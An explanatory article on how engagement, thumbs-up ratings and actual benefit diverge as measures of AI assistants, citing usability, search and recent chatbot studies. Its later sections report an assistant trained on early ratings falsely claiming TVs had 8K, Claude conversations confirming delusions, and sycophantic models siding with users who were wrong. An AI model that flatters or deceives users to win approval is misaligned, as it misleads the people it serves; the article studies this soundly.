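# Engagement, reported satisfaction and actual benefit as measures of an AI assistant

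## What are engagement, reported satisfaction and actual benefit?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, write code, ask about symptoms and revise for exams, and some people talk to companion chatbots for company. There are several ways to judge how well an assistant serves its users. Engagement is how much they use it. Reported satisfaction is what they say they think of it or its answers. Actual benefit is the difference it makes to something they have reason to care about, compared with what would have happened without it. The three often agree, but any of them can rise while another falls.

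### Who collects each measure, and at what cost

Engagement covers minutes spent, messages sent, the number of users active each day or week, and the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. The company that runs the assistant gets these numbers from its own servers, almost immediately and at almost no cost. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day and over 700 million weekly active users, with tutoring in about one message in ten. Message counts cannot show how many of the people who asked for tutoring learned anything.

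Users report satisfaction by giving an answer a thumbs up or down, choosing between two answers side by side, or giving a score in a survey. Companies collect most of this feedback, during the conversation or just after, though outside researchers run surveys too. Clicking takes little effort, but users have to choose to do it. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes early feedback on an assistant that Adobe built for business customers. Users gave no vote in 76% of interactions, and one person gave about 30% of all the feedback.

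Measuring actual benefit requires an outcome, meaning a state of the user or their work, measured separately from anyone's opinion of the assistant. Examples include exam scores, whether code works, blood pressure, and scores on a loneliness or depression questionnaire. These questionnaires are self-reports, but people report on their own lives rather than on the product. Universities, hospitals and employers hold most of this information, and the company that makes the assistant often never sees it. Researchers who want it have to recruit people, arrange a comparison and wait, sometimes for months.

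### A student and a problem set

Suppose Ana, a first-year student, has ten statistics problems due on Friday and an exam three weeks later, which she will take without an AI assistant. If she never used an assistant at all, she would score 65 out of 100 on the exam. Here are three ways her evening might go.

In one, she shows the assistant her attempt at each problem, it explains the step she missed, and she tries again. In another, she pastes in each problem, gets a full solution, and asks for simpler wording until it sounds like her own. She has a pleasant evening and hands in a nearly perfect problem set. In the last, she asks for the answers, and the assistant points out that she keeps treating two dependent events as independent, gives a counterexample, and suggests that she redo five of the problems herself. She is mildly annoyed, closes the window and redoes them.

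| Evening | Minutes | Messages | Back that week? | Rating | Exam score | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 70 | 40 | Yes | Thumbs up | 75 | +10 |
| Full solutions | 70 | 45 | Yes | Thumbs up | 55 | −10 |
| Short correction | 6 | 5 | No | Thumbs down | 82 | +17 |

The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the measures can diverge, not how often they do. Someone who saw only the minutes, messages and votes could not tell the tutoring evening from the evening of full solutions, and would rank the short correction last. Ana's votes are sincere, but she casts them before the exam, when she can't yet know how much each evening helped her result.

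Ana's exam score falls after the full solutions because she read answers instead of practising working them out herself, which she has to do in the exam. Her mark on the problem set went up, though. A researcher who used that mark as the outcome would record a benefit, and would be right if Ana needed only the mark and never had to sit the exam. So any claim about benefit depends on which outcome the user has reason to care about, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

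### The research terms

Ana's 65 is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the assistant or with another version of it. Nobody can observe it, because she either used the assistant or did not. Comparing her with classmates who never use an assistant is unreliable, because they may have been stronger or weaker students to begin with.

A randomised controlled trial gets round this by comparing groups chosen at random. Researchers might toss a coin for each of 400 students to decide whether they get the assistant or the usual textbook. The two groups will then differ only by chance in diligence, talent and everything else, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger. If the assistant group later scores higher by more than chance would explain, the researchers can credit the assistant. But this is an average effect, so they still can't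 tell how much difference the assistant made to Ana.

A trial also has to randomise the thing whose effect it is studying. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, illustrate this with a four-week chatbot trial. The trial's researchers randomised the type of chatbot and of conversation but let people choose how much they chatted. Heavier users ended up worse off on some measures, but the trial cannot show that the extra chatting was the cause because the amount of use was not randomised. Li and colleagues add that a system's behaviour, a change in how people use it and an outcome that people report are "not interchangeable" as evidence.

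An A/B test is a company's own experiment, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product. It can be as rigorous as an academic trial and is often far larger, but it usually compares users' behaviour or ratings rather than outcomes such as learning. It can therefore establish that version B brings more people back without showing whether version B teaches them anything. If every student responded as Ana does, a test between full solutions and short corrections would favour full solutions on minutes spent, return visits and votes. Companies can also measure outcomes in these tests. Maharaj and colleagues planned A/B tests of their assistant's effect on customers' productivity as well as their engagement.

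Trials measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. Suppose scores on Ana's statistics exam average 65 with an SD of 10. If they follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score between 55 and 75. An assistant that adds 5 points has an effect of 0.5 SD, enough to move an average student above about 69% of students who didn't use it. Researchers can use the same unit for a loneliness scale, which allows rough comparisons, but half an SD in loneliness and half an SD in exam scores may not be equally important.

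A proxy is a measure used in place of one that is harder to get. Maharaj and colleagues wanted to raise customers' productivity and creativity, but such effects take time to appear, so they tracked the correctness of answers, assuming that a more correct assistant would eventually help people more. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks, and says it cares more whether users leave having done what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The return rate is therefore a proxy for usefulness. It would be a bad one in Ana's case, and whether it is a good one in general is an empirical question.

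Proxies matter more when a company uses them as a reward signal, a score used in training to make a model produce more of the answers that score highly. Ana's thumbs down does no harm if the company only records it in a report, but training on it makes the next model a little less likely to give the short correction that taught her most.

### Older attempts to measure the same things

Engineers were separating such measures long before chatbots. The usual reference is the International Organization for Standardization's usability standard, ISO 9241-11. Its first edition, *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), divides usability into effectiveness (how accurately and completely users achieve specified goals), efficiency (the resources they use relative to what they achieve) and satisfaction (freedom from discomfort, and a positive attitude to the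 product). Evaluators should normally take at least one measure of each, and the standard gives no general rule for combining them. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), widens satisfaction to cover how far users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. It separately lists harm from use, meaning bad consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment.

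Effectiveness is the component closest to actual benefit, but it can be high even when the user would have done just as well without the assistant. It also takes the goal as given, so if the goal is "finish the problem set", the evening of full solutions counts as highly effective. Engagement is not one of the components, and time appears under efficiency as something the user spends.

According to the 1998 edition, users' own perceptions can give an indication of effectiveness and efficiency when evaluators cannot get objective measures. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) suggests that this indication is weak. Hornbæk and Law asked the researchers behind 386 published studies for their raw data and obtained usable sets from 73. They then computed correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two measures have no tendency to rise or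 fall together. Effectiveness and efficiency correlated at .247, efficiency and satisfaction at .196, and effectiveness and satisfaction at .164. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is under 3% for effectiveness and satisfaction. In the six studies that asked people how well they had done, their answers correlated with their measured performance at .22 on average, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero.

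Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, gathered data from 90 usability tests of the kind that companies run before a release. Most covered short, closed tasks such as filing an expense report or putting paper in a printer. When testers asked for a rating straight after each task, satisfaction correlated with completion, speed and freedom from error at between .44 and .51. When they asked only once, at the end of the session, the correlations were between .16 and .25. Sauro and Lewis suspect that the later ratings also reflect past experience, the brand and other factors. They also note that people may never learn of a mistake in the finished result, as opposed to a slip along the way, and a mistake they don't notice can't lower their rating.

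The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Ratings match performance moderately well when the task is small, the result is visible and people give their rating immediately. Ana also rates the full solutions immediately, but she can't yet see what she has learned.

A closer ancestor of today's assistants is the spoken dialogue system, such as a telephone service that gives train times. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to score such systems with a single formula:

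Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ (kappa) measures task success, meaning how often the details exchanged in the call match the correct ones, corrected for chance matches. Each c is a cost, such as the number of turns, the time taken, or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts these measures on one scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and w come from a regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of success and costs that best predicts callers' satisfaction ratings.

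A longer conversation counts against the system here, whereas more messages or minutes are usually read as a good sign. But satisfaction sets the weights, so task success matters only as far as it pleases callers. Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data, in which repairs get a weight of .78 and success a weight of .40. The agent whose callers succeed less often scores higher because it annoys them less, although the difference is not statistically significant. Walker and colleagues add that an evaluator who has the weights no longer needs to collect ratings, because the formula predicts them. The formula then serves as a proxy for satisfaction, which is itself a proxy for benefit. Users also do not always prefer shorter conversations. *What can I say?* (Walker, Fromer and colleagues, 1998) compared two voice interfaces to email, and users preferred the one that took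 more turns and more time, perhaps because it was more predictable.

Research on business software came closest to this division between engagement, reported satisfaction and actual benefit. DeLone and McLean (2003) updated their 1992 model in *The DeLone and McLean Model of Information Systems Success*. TheorizeIt's *Delone and McLean IS success model* lists the model's six dimensions, which include separate entries for use, user satisfaction and net benefits.

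### Why the measures were easy to merge

Although specialists kept these things apart, many people treated them as one, mostly because this did little damage with simple tools. Someone who looks up a train wants one fact, gets it within a minute and finds out at the station whether it was right. If the service was wrong or slow, she thinks less of it and uses another next time. Because the result shapes her opinion of the service and therefore whether she returns, a company that counts return visits learns something about how well it serves her. An older review by Nielsen and Levy, which Hornbæk and Law discuss, found that in about three quarters of cases users preferred the system they performed better with.

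That reasoning holds only if the user can judge the result soon and is free to leave. Often neither is true of a general-purpose assistant's users. Ana finds out whether her evening was useful three weeks later, if she connects the outcome to that evening at all, and an employee may have to use whatever assistant the firm has bought. Maharaj and colleagues saw the first condition fail at Adobe. An early version of their assistant had an error rate above 50%, yet in surveys and feedback sessions users did not seem to think it was nearly that high. Users could fix some of the errors by rephrasing the question, and so forgave them. Other answers were wrong but looked right, and a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to vote it down.

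## What do time spent and return visits show?

A company's logs record when a user opens an assistant, what messages she sends and when she stops. Companies mostly treat more time spent and more return visits as better. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes a shopping assistant, counts more seconds spent on an answer or more people coming back as an improvement. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares two versions of an assistant for sports data. With the newer version, the share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high, and the share of sessions with at least three questions was 1.50 times as high. The older version ran in July and the newer one in October, so the sporting calendar may explain part of the difference. Even if the new version caused the whole difference, users may have stayed longer and come back for reasons that have little to do with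 being better off.

### Why a session runs long

A long session can reflect value, difficulty, enjoyment or compulsion. Ana's seventy minutes of tutoring were long because each explanation gave her something to try. She could also spend seventy minutes rewording one question that the assistant keeps misreading, or chatting about a novel because she enjoys it. Or she might mean to stop at ten o'clock, carry on past eleven and regret it. The log would show seventy minutes in each case, as it would if she left the chat open while cooking dinner. Because of such idle time, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, counts no session as longer than 120 minutes.

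In web search, difficulty accounts for a large share of long sessions. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) had outside judges read 3,000 sessions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing, each with at least three different queries on one subject. The judges labelled about 40% as exploring, meaning open-ended learning, and 36% as struggling, meaning trouble finding something. Another 23% were exploring with some struggle. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the judges thought more than 75% of the exploring sessions had succeeded, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones.

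The judges could tell the sessions apart because they saw the queries. People who struggled mostly reused the words of their first query, while people who explored dropped old terms, added new ones and spent longer on the pages they opened. Hassan and colleagues trained a classifier on features like these. An assistant's log contains whole conversations, so a company that analyses the text should be able to spot many struggling users. It will have more trouble spotting benefit, because the log of Ana's evening of full solutions looks like a success throughout.

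Long sessions can also accompany attachment to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may not have prolonged the conversations, because users who were already absorbed may have written more messages of every kind. Either way, the length of these conversations is not evidence that the chatbot was good for the users.

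### Why people come back

A user may come back because the assistant helped her last time, out of habit, because she has grown attached to it, because it did not solve her problem, or because it is the only one her employer pays for. Ana spent an evening getting full solutions from the assistant and learned so little that she cannot do the following week's problems, which gives her a reason to return.

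Some early use comes from curiosity. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which messages, conversations and days of use all declined, whichever version people had. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a company tuned a chatbot for engagement, measures the effects of each change over one week. A change that makes the chatbot more novel could raise engagement that week and have no effect a month later.

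### Leaving without a click

Search users sometimes leave without clicking or searching again because the results page has already answered their question, for example by showing the weather or an exchange rate. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this "good abandonment" in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. They argued that search engineers, who used to treat a query that led to no click as a failure, were often mistaken.

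Researchers sampled queries from Google's 2008 logs that were not followed by a click or another query within 24 hours, and judged how many an ideal results page could have answered by itself. On phones the share was 54.8% in the United States, 49.8% in China and 32.3% in Japan. On PCs it was 31.8%, 23.3% and 19.0%, respectively. These are upper bounds, and they depend on the researchers' guesses about what people wanted. When they checked the pages Google actually returned, they thought the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on PCs.

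Guessing from a log what a searcher wanted is risky even for people who know search well. One of the three researchers was watching a basketball team called IUPUI and searched for the name on his phone. The researchers would have classed the query as an attempt to reach a website, and counted it as a failure if he clicked on nothing. He only wanted to know which university it was, and he found the answer on the results page.

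*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) still described good abandonment as hard to predict. The same problem arises in nearly every conversation with an assistant, because the assistant normally answers directly, leaving the user nothing to click. Someone who asks one question and leaves may have got exactly what she needed, or may have given up.

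### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by over 30%, because people clicked on more advertisements, which looked relevant next to the bad results. Bing's executives tracked progress by Bing's share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug would have counted as a success on both measures.

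Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting up the query count:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has 20 Bing sessions a month and types 2 queries in each, or 40 queries in total. If poor results raise her average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 44, though she uses Bing no more often. She may later move five of her 20 sessions to a rival, which lowers the total to 33, but the experiment may be over by then.

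The Bing team therefore wanted sessions per user to rise, reasoning that satisfied users come more often. It also wanted queries per session to fall, because people like to find things quickly. But a fall was good only if users finished what they came to do, since it could also mean that they were giving up.

Worse service can also lower the query count. Google Research's *Speed Matters* reports experiments in which delaying search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. A delay makes every search more tiresome, so people search less. Google took this drop to mean that, all other things being equal, more searches reflect more satisfied users. Other things were not equal at Bing, where bad results meant that each task took more searches.

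### Does Bing's remedy work for assistants?

Counting sessions works fairly well for search because most tasks are short, users can easily switch to a rival, and the need to look things up mostly arises outside the search engine. Assistants meet these conditions less often. If a programmer fails to fix a bug at night and returns to it in the morning, the log shows two sessions for one unsolved problem. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify tasks. Companies that run assistants can come closer to doing this because they have the text of the conversations.

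Tasks per user can also rise for bad reasons. If Ana only reads solutions, she will need the assistant for every problem set, while a good tutor would teach her to solve the problems herself. People may also stay with a mediocre assistant because it holds months of their files and past conversations. Sessions per user is still a better measure than messages, since an assistant can't raise it by making people repeat themselves in one sitting. It is least reliable in tutoring and companionship, where needing the assistant less may be part of getting better. The return rates that OpenAI tracks can mislead in the same way.

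### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that engagement can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest hoped someone would take it away.

Their model concerns a feed of posts or videos. It divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and treats the deliberate self's preferences as what the user really wants. While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which is worth W. After each item the deliberate self stays interested with probability q, and once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. The user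 may still continue, because after each item the impulsive self wants one more with probability p, and when it does, the user carries on regardless of what the deliberate self prefers. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, she consumes another p/(1 − p) items and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives:

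Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is below zero, the deliberate self never opens the feed, and both quantities are zero. Here are five versions of a feed, with W set to 1:

| Version | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
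| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Stretched out | 1.2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test on session length would show the same gain, from 5 items to 9, for the second, third and fourth versions. Only the second makes the user better off. In the fourth, the content takes longer to deliver what she came for, like a series of instructional videos where one short one would do, and impulse plays no part. An assistant could do the same by spreading one answer over several turns. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging version differs from the best one, it must either be more moreish or last longer while giving less value per item.

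If the company makes the original feed steadily more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.83, when they average 10 items and the user's utility is zero. Any further increase makes her quit, so engagement climbs and then collapses. In the model, engagement works well as a measure when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether that holds, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people come as well as how long they stay, or inserting a break. People who are still interested will carry on after the break, while those who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave.

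The model fits assistants imperfectly. A user has to type each message, which gives the deliberate self more chances to stop than an endless feed does, though an assistant that ends every answer by offering a next step removes some of that effort. More importantly, the user in the model can estimate what a visit is worth to her, and stops coming when that value is negative. Ana can't make that estimate before the exam. Neither of her selves objects to the full solutions, so she could go on using them while her score falls, and the company might never see the collapse in use that would warn it. The deliberate self may also be wrong sometimes, since someone who planned to work but talked about a novel instead may not regret it.

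Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to get around the problem by using the timing of return visits instead of the length of sessions. In their model, each past visit at time t′ raises the rate of new visits at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of utility. Each α sets how many further visits a past visit triggers, and each β sets how quickly that effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster (β₁ > β₂) and prove that, under mild conditions, the record of visits is enough to separate impulse from utility. In simulations, choosing content by estimated utility served users much better than choosing it by engagement.

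The method depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster than utility. The model leaves out long-term addiction, and a lasting habit or an attachment to a companion chatbot would look like utility because it also fades slowly. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, which they had built so that impulse faded quickly.

### Assistants that work unattended

Some assistants can work by themselves for hours on a single instruction. Suppose a bookkeeper checks invoices with an assistant's help and sends it 30 messages a day. If a newer version can take the whole week's invoices at once, she might send one instruction on Monday and spend ten minutes checking the result. Her messages would fall from 150 a week to two or three, and she would open the assistant on one day instead of five, so her log would look much the same as if she had almost given up on it.

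Kleinberg and colleagues' W falls close to zero while the assistant works alone, because she can do something else in the meantime. She spends time only on instructing it and checking its work. A company could count the assistant's working hours instead of hers, but a job may run for eight hours because it is large or because the program is stuck. The number of tasks she hands over is more informative, and it may rise even as she messages the assistant less, if she has other work to delegate. But it doesn't show whether the invoices were right.

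### Heavy and light users of Bing Chat

Microsoft's Semantic Telemetry project uses language models to label chat logs by topic, difficulty, the user's expertise and other features. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* compares light, medium and heavy users in a random sample of 45,000 Bing Chat users from May 2024. Light users had one active session a week, medium users two or three, and heavy users four or more. Heavy users did the most professional and complex work, much of it programming, while light users tended to look things up as they would in a search engine.

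People may come back often because the assistant helps them with hard tasks, or because their demanding jobs give them more to ask. Microsoft's interpretation is close to the first, but comparing light and heavy users within one month can't distinguish between the two. Microsoft also found that complex tasks rose from 35.9% of novices' chats in January 2024 to 67.2% in August, and concluded that novices were learning quickly. They may have been, but it's also possible that different people were using Bing Chat by August, since the novice label describes someone's knowledge of the topic in a given conversation, not a fixed group of people.

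Experts scored as satisfied only when the assistant matched their expertise, and novices scored lowest whatever its level. A language model produced these scores by rating each conversation against a 20-question rubric. Users weren't asked, so the scores are a proxy for reported satisfaction and could partly reflect how novices write. Microsoft compared the scores with users' expertise but not with how much they used the assistant, so we can't tell whether heavy users were more satisfied than light ones, let alone better off. The findings also describe an assistant from 2024, and people now delegate much longer tasks.

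### What engagement is good for

Engagement data have the advantage of covering all users, including those who never rate a response. They also don't depend on users' memory or their wish to please the researcher. If someone says in a survey that she uses an assistant twice a week but actually opens it every night, the log will show the nightly use. Companies can still inflate the numbers, for instance by sending reminders.

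The data also arrive quickly and can show small changes. Google could detect a fall of 0.2% in searches. If messages to an assistant drop by a third between one Tuesday and the next, with no holiday to explain it, something has probably broken, and engineers can start looking within the hour instead of waiting for complaints. A sudden rise can also be a sign of a fault. Kohavi's book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its main title with the 2012 paper, describes an alert at Bing triggered by unusually high revenue from a new advertisement layout. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, like a system that logs revenue twice or a page that displays only advertisements. In this case revenue really had risen by about 12%, and Bing's measures of user experience had not worsened significantly.

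## What do thumbs-up votes and ratings show?

Thumbs-up votes and survey scores are strong evidence of whether the users who gave them liked an assistant. A log can show that Ana spent seventy minutes with the assistant, but only Ana can say whether she liked it. A company misreads these ratings if it treats the votes of a few users as the opinion of all of them, or treats approval as proof of benefit.

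### Who votes

People don't vote on most replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers made about 36,000 requests and voted on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Adobe's early users voted unusually often, in about a quarter of interactions.

A small number of votes would matter little if the voters were typical of all users. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 600 of them are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied users vote and 1.5% of the others do, the company gets 24 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, an approval rate of 80%. If the two groups swap voting rates, it gets 9 up and 16 down, or 36%, even though the same 600 users are satisfied.

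Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the mood of each message that developers sent after one of the assistant's replies. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so this method picked up an opinion roughly 13 times as often as the vote buttons did. Complaints may outnumber praise because developers have to write again to fix a bad answer but can go back to work after a good one.

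Unrepresentative voters bias the results of an A/B test less, because both versions get a similar mix of users. But one version may prompt more people to vote. If a friendlier version leads more of its contented users to click thumbs-up, its approval rate rises even though no more of its users are content.

### Votes that come too early

Ana votes on her evening three weeks before the exam, so her vote can't reflect her result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated this problem with a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three sets, but the customer can't. Buying a set without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If she buys a suitable set, the score is the lowest price of any suitable set divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 set would have done scores 0.8.

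Liang and colleagues trained a small language model on the preferences of simulated customers, who judged each conversation before they learned how the purchase turned out. During training, customers' satisfaction rose steadily, but their true score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the TVs had 8K resolution when none did. With an honest chatbot, that customer would have left disappointed but scored 0 instead of −1.

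When the simulated customers saw the outcome before judging, training raised both satisfaction and the true score. A language model played the customers, so these results show how early ratings can reward a false promise, but they don't measure how often real shoppers fall for one. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people, who were better served and more satisfied by the version trained on judgements made after seeing the outcome.

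Waiting to ask a user for a rating only helps if she has found out by then whether the assistant's answer was right. She can look up a television's resolution, but she may never learn whether her sister meant to insult her.

### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

The largest study of what users approve of comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these results.

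The researchers distinguish three forms of distortion potential. In reality distortion potential, the assistant confirms a doubtful belief or supplies false information, for example by agreeing that the user's neighbours are spying on her. In value judgement distortion potential, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or whether someone is a good person. In action distortion potential, she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, for example by having the assistant write a message ending a relationship.

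Sharma and colleagues took about 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. One language model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as ordinary coding help. A more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since grading a moderate case as severe would still meet it.

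Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

| Form of potential | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each form. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some form, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

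Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise just because people who discuss their relationships give more generous ratings than people who write code.

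Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or judgement, or to have acted on the assistant's words. Approval was well below the overall rate when users had adopted a value judgement from the assistant or carried out an action it had scripted, but above the overall rate when they had adopted a false belief. In the December sample, some people had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and then written things like "it wasn't me". Most people who had come to believe in a conspiracy kept believing in it, even when they had ended relationships or lost money over it.

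This contrast fits the idea that people rate an answer lower once they see that it has hurt them, but the method itself produces some of it. The model often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, and a user who has just expressed regret about taking Claude's advice is likely to vote it down. It identified an adopted belief by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. The comparison leaves out users whose scripted messages were well received, and those who regretted the messages but never came back to say so. The ratings therefore can't show how people in general feel after acting on Claude's advice.

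Sharma and colleagues inferred harm from text, without interviewing users or following what happened to them. Users also chose whether to rate a conversation, and may have picked the ones that went especially well or badly. The study therefore shows that approval ratings didn't reveal these risks among people who chose to vote, but it doesn't show that most of the highly rated conversations did any damage.

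A rising approval rate can also hide a smaller problem. The thumbs-up share of votes rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose too, though it stayed below 10%. That share is too small to explain the rise in approval, which may reflect better models or a change in who votes. But someone at Anthropic who watched only the approval rate would have seen the product steadily improving and missed the increase in conversations with such potential.

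Since companies use people's preferences in training, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It didn't favour disempowering answers as the voters did, but it didn't select against them either.

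### The appeal of agreement

Sharma and colleagues could only observe past conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* describes these experiments, in which they controlled whether the assistant agreed with the user.

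Cheng and colleagues first checked how common sycophancy was. In 2025, they gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next, so current models may do better.

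The experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a single reply, which either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the chatbot's instructions. For half the participants, it was to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and for the other half, as the opposite.

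The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing version than with the disapproving one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
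| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Among people who discussed their own conflicts, agreement raised the rated quality of the replies by about 9% and the stated likelihood of coming back by 13%. It lowered their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour by about 10%. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Three quarters of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with half of those who had read an agreeing one. This may be partly because the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

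Participants didn't seem to notice that the agreeing chatbot was taking their side. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the disapproving chatbot. Someone who asks an adviser for an outside view, and mistakes agreement for an independent opinion, has good reason to give a high rating.

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. People rated its quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how much an agreeing reply swayed them. So ratings can change without any change in the answer or a significant change in its effect on the reader.

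The first experiment also compared a warm, informal style with a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no reliable effect of its own on rated quality or on the likelihood of asking again. So people in these experiments rewarded agreement much more clearly than friendliness.

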